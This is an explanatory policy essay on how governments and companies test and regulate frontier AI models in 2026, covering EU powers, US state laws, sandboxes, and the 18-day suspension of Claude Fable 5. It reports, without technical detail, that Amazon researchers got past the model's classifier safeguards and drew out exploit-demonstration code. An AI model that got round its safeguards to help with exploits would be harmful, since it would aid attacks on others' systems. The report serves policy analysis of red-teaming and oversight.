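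In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they would embed outside evaluators within their companies. An evaluator who works there for months could watch a model develop and see how staff use it before launch, which a tester with 30 days cannot do. But the company controls what the evaluator sees, so the arrangement is most useful if the evaluator can also warn a government or publish without the company's approval.

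In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Six countries also signed, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not. Nobody has explained how to enforce the agreement.

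### Testing without consent

The European Commission has had compulsory powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider complies when documents aren't enough to tell. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it.

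The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have no powers comparable to the European Commission's. But the Commission doesn't check every model before release, so a provider can launch a model and answer the Commission's questions afterward.

### What three states require

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and control serious risks. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

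New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must register with the state, publish a framework and reports on their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

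Illinois has similar rules, also from the start of 2027, and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. The auditors check whether the company complies with the law, which is useful but differs from testing the model, because a company can fully follow a weak safety framework.

New York may come closer to testing. It has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks. How much the centre can find out will depend on the access developers give it.

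California has also passed two laws about outside checkers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released non-binding recommendations that go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

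### Fable 5's three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

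One unnamed person close to Anthropic told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald. No law provides for such an approval, so any approval was probably informal.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

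The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tested how much an attacker would gain from this by giving the same tasks to less capable models, and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small, older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

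It was right to compare the new model with older ones, because withdrawing it prevents very little if an attacker can get the same help from an older model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic ran the test itself while it was trying to get its product back on the market. The result also applies only to the abilities that Amazon's method drew out, and a better method might have revealed abilities that older models lack.

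Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker could still get past it occasionally, though Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail needed for an attack. The classifier also blocks more of honest users' ordinary coding requests.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement included no figures from those tests, such as how many attacks CAISI tried or how many succeeded.

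Nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a company has to withdraw a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun to draft a severity scale. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A common scale would help, but someone other than the companies should decide which score is high enough to stop a release.

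### On what authority?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, as Lawfare explains. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control exports of computer chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions. One is a rule about exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

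Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this basis "novel and uncertain". The order covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce did not explain which military intelligence use it feared. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, because someone abroad who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

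Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the export rules let companies give foreigners in the US the machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert could laboriously work out the original code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why answering questions should be an export just because someone could use the answers to copy the model.

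On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce for its legal basis and evidence. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

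Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

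The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. These events came within weeks of an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing. The American system is less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that can lose its main product in 90 minutes has a strong reason to volunteer for tests. However, volunteering did not stop Anthropic from losing its product.

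### Three views on who should decide

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new AI standards body in July 2026. It would be patterned on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would write the tests, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on those that concern national security, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could offer a model in the US only if it passed them, SiliconANGLE reports.

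An industry body can attract skilled staff by paying more than a government can, and it can start sooner because it doesn't need a new law. Starting with voluntary tests also gives it time to find out which ones work before any release depends on them. However, it risks capture because it will judge the companies that fund it. Government oversight reduces that risk only if the overseers understand the tests well enough to notice lenient ones.

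Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as the main disagreement between the two men, who both want the US to lead and want rules only for the most powerful models. On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

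An agency of this kind could stop a company that refuses to cooperate, which no voluntary body can do. But it would need enough experts to judge each model within weeks. Wrongly blocking a model would delay useful products, including tools for finding software flaws before criminals do, and wrongly passing one would let the developer point to the approval when something went wrong.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes licensing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, should certify developers that opt in. Those developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. Like a sandbox, this would offer legal relief in return for supervision.

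The Fable 5 affair gives opponents of licensing a good argument. An official who can block any model can do so for political reasons or on weak evidence, and a company that depends on the official's approval will hesitate to complain. Licensing can also protect large developers, which can afford the process, from competition by small ones that can't. Supporters can answer that Commerce acted without a licensing law, and that a proper one would have required criteria, evidence and an appeal. A good statute would have made the suspension much harder to impose on this evidence, but it would also have given the government a permanent power that it can now claim only by stretching export law.

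### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Hassabis hoped that his proposed standards body would start work by the end of the year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the idea (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It does not appear to have opened by early December. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He was still calling for international standards on 4 December, when he backed voluntary principles that King Charles presented to AI companies in London (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

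No federal agency can yet block a model in the way Amodei wants. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would come fairly close to allowing this. It would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launch, but could release the model without waiting if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

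That last provision protects developers if the agency never answers, but it also means an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. The top-ranked model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks, which is less than the full 60 days, so companies would have a commercial reason to resist extensions.

The bill was still in committee, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to start again, as would Senator Cruz with his SANDBOX Act. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party might need 40 Republicans in the House and 11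 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports to Congress, have a better chance.

On paper, federal policy is closest to Ball's position, because the executive order still rules out licensing and the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. But the Commerce Department still claims the power it used in June.

### How a sandbox compares

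The table sets these arrangements beside an EU AI sandbox, which has clearer written rules than most.

| | EU AI sandbox | CAISI | European Commission | State laws | Hassabis's body (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Any provider of an eligible AI system, by choice | Developers that sign an agreement | No entry; covers all providers of general-purpose models | No entry; covers large developers | Developers of the most advanced models, by choice at first |
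| Who tests | Mostly the firm, under supervision | Government specialists | The Commission or experts it appoints | The developer; auditors check compliance in Illinois from 2028 | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Access | What the sandbox plan sets out | The model, often without its safeguards | Documents, the model and source code | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The model, up to 30 days before release |
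| Legal relief | No AI Act fines for firms that follow the plan in good faith | None | None | None | None announced |
| After a bad result | The authority can suspend the test | The developer decides what to do | Orders, fines, or removal from the EU market | Fines for breaking the law's duties | Advice at first, later no US release |
| What the public sees | Exit report if the firm agrees, and a yearly summary | Some results, with no duty to publish | Little, since firms' confidential information has legal protection | Safety frameworks, and reports on models in New York | Technical details, if developers follow its advice |

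CAISI has the best access to models but no power over developers. The European Commission, which has the most power, usually acts after a model has launched. Only the regulatory sandbox gives developers any legal relief, and it doesn't accept models.

### What a sandbox would add

If a government changed that rule and opened a sandbox to general-purpose models, the main advantage would be a legal basis that both sides could read in advance and a plan stating which result counts as a failure and what happens then. Anthropic had neither in June. It learned of the government's standard when it received the order, and even then it had to guess what the evidence was.

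However, a plan would bind only the authorities that had signed it. If Fable 5 had gone through a sandbox at NIST, another part of the Commerce Department could still have written the same letter two days later. Utah's agreement with Doctronic similarly doesn't bind the federal drug regulator. To protect a developer from such an order, Congress would have to write into law when, and on what evidence, an agency may override a test result.

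A sandbox could also make it safer for developers to admit problems. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model currently has a reason to keep quiet, because it may lose the product if it tells the government. A sandbox for models could build on the EU's protection from fines by exempting developers from penalties for faults they report before launch and fix as agreed. The exemption should not cover harm to other people or prevent the authority from delaying the launch, because a company could then escape the legal consequences simply by confessing.

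The same protection could extend to outsiders. Amazon's researchers found something that several official and private testers had missed or thought unimportant. If there had been an agreed route for such reports, Anthropic and CAISI could have received the evidence together and had, say, three days to test it. They might well have reached the same conclusion they did in late June, without an 18-day suspension.

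Smaller developers would probably gain the most from a sandbox. CAISI has announced agreements with five companies, all of them large or very well funded. Hassabis would not expect start-ups or universities to take part in his scheme, and New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These limits are reasonable while only a few rich companies can build the most capable models. But a small company can download a model with published weights and retrain it, and may give it a dangerous ability without knowing how to check for it. An always-open sandbox with free places would let that company have its model tested.

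### What a sandbox would lack

Entry would still be voluntary, and legal relief would be a weak incentive in the US because developers face few federal rules on models. They might value protection from another sudden export order more than any waiver.

A sandbox authority would also lack the testers. Gottheimer argues that even specialist testing companies can't replace a government review, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. A financial or consumer regulator would have even less of both. Such an authority could handle the application, the plan and the legal relief, and leave the testing to CAISI or UK AISI. This would work only if the specialists had time to spare and could tell the authority enough about a classified result for it to act. A failure that the specialists weren't allowed to explain would be a poor basis for a decision that the developer might challenge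 in court.

A sandbox authority usually can't stop the launch of a model that did badly in its test. A legislature could require a pass before release, but that would turn the scheme into the kind of licensing agency that Amodei wants and Ball opposes. It would also make the sandbox less useful, since developers speak less freely to officials who can block their product. A smaller step would be to let the authority ask another body, such as the Commission in Europe, to act on a serious result. The developer would know from the start that leaving the sandbox wouldn't prevent this, and the staff who advised the developer wouldn't have to decide whether the model can launch.
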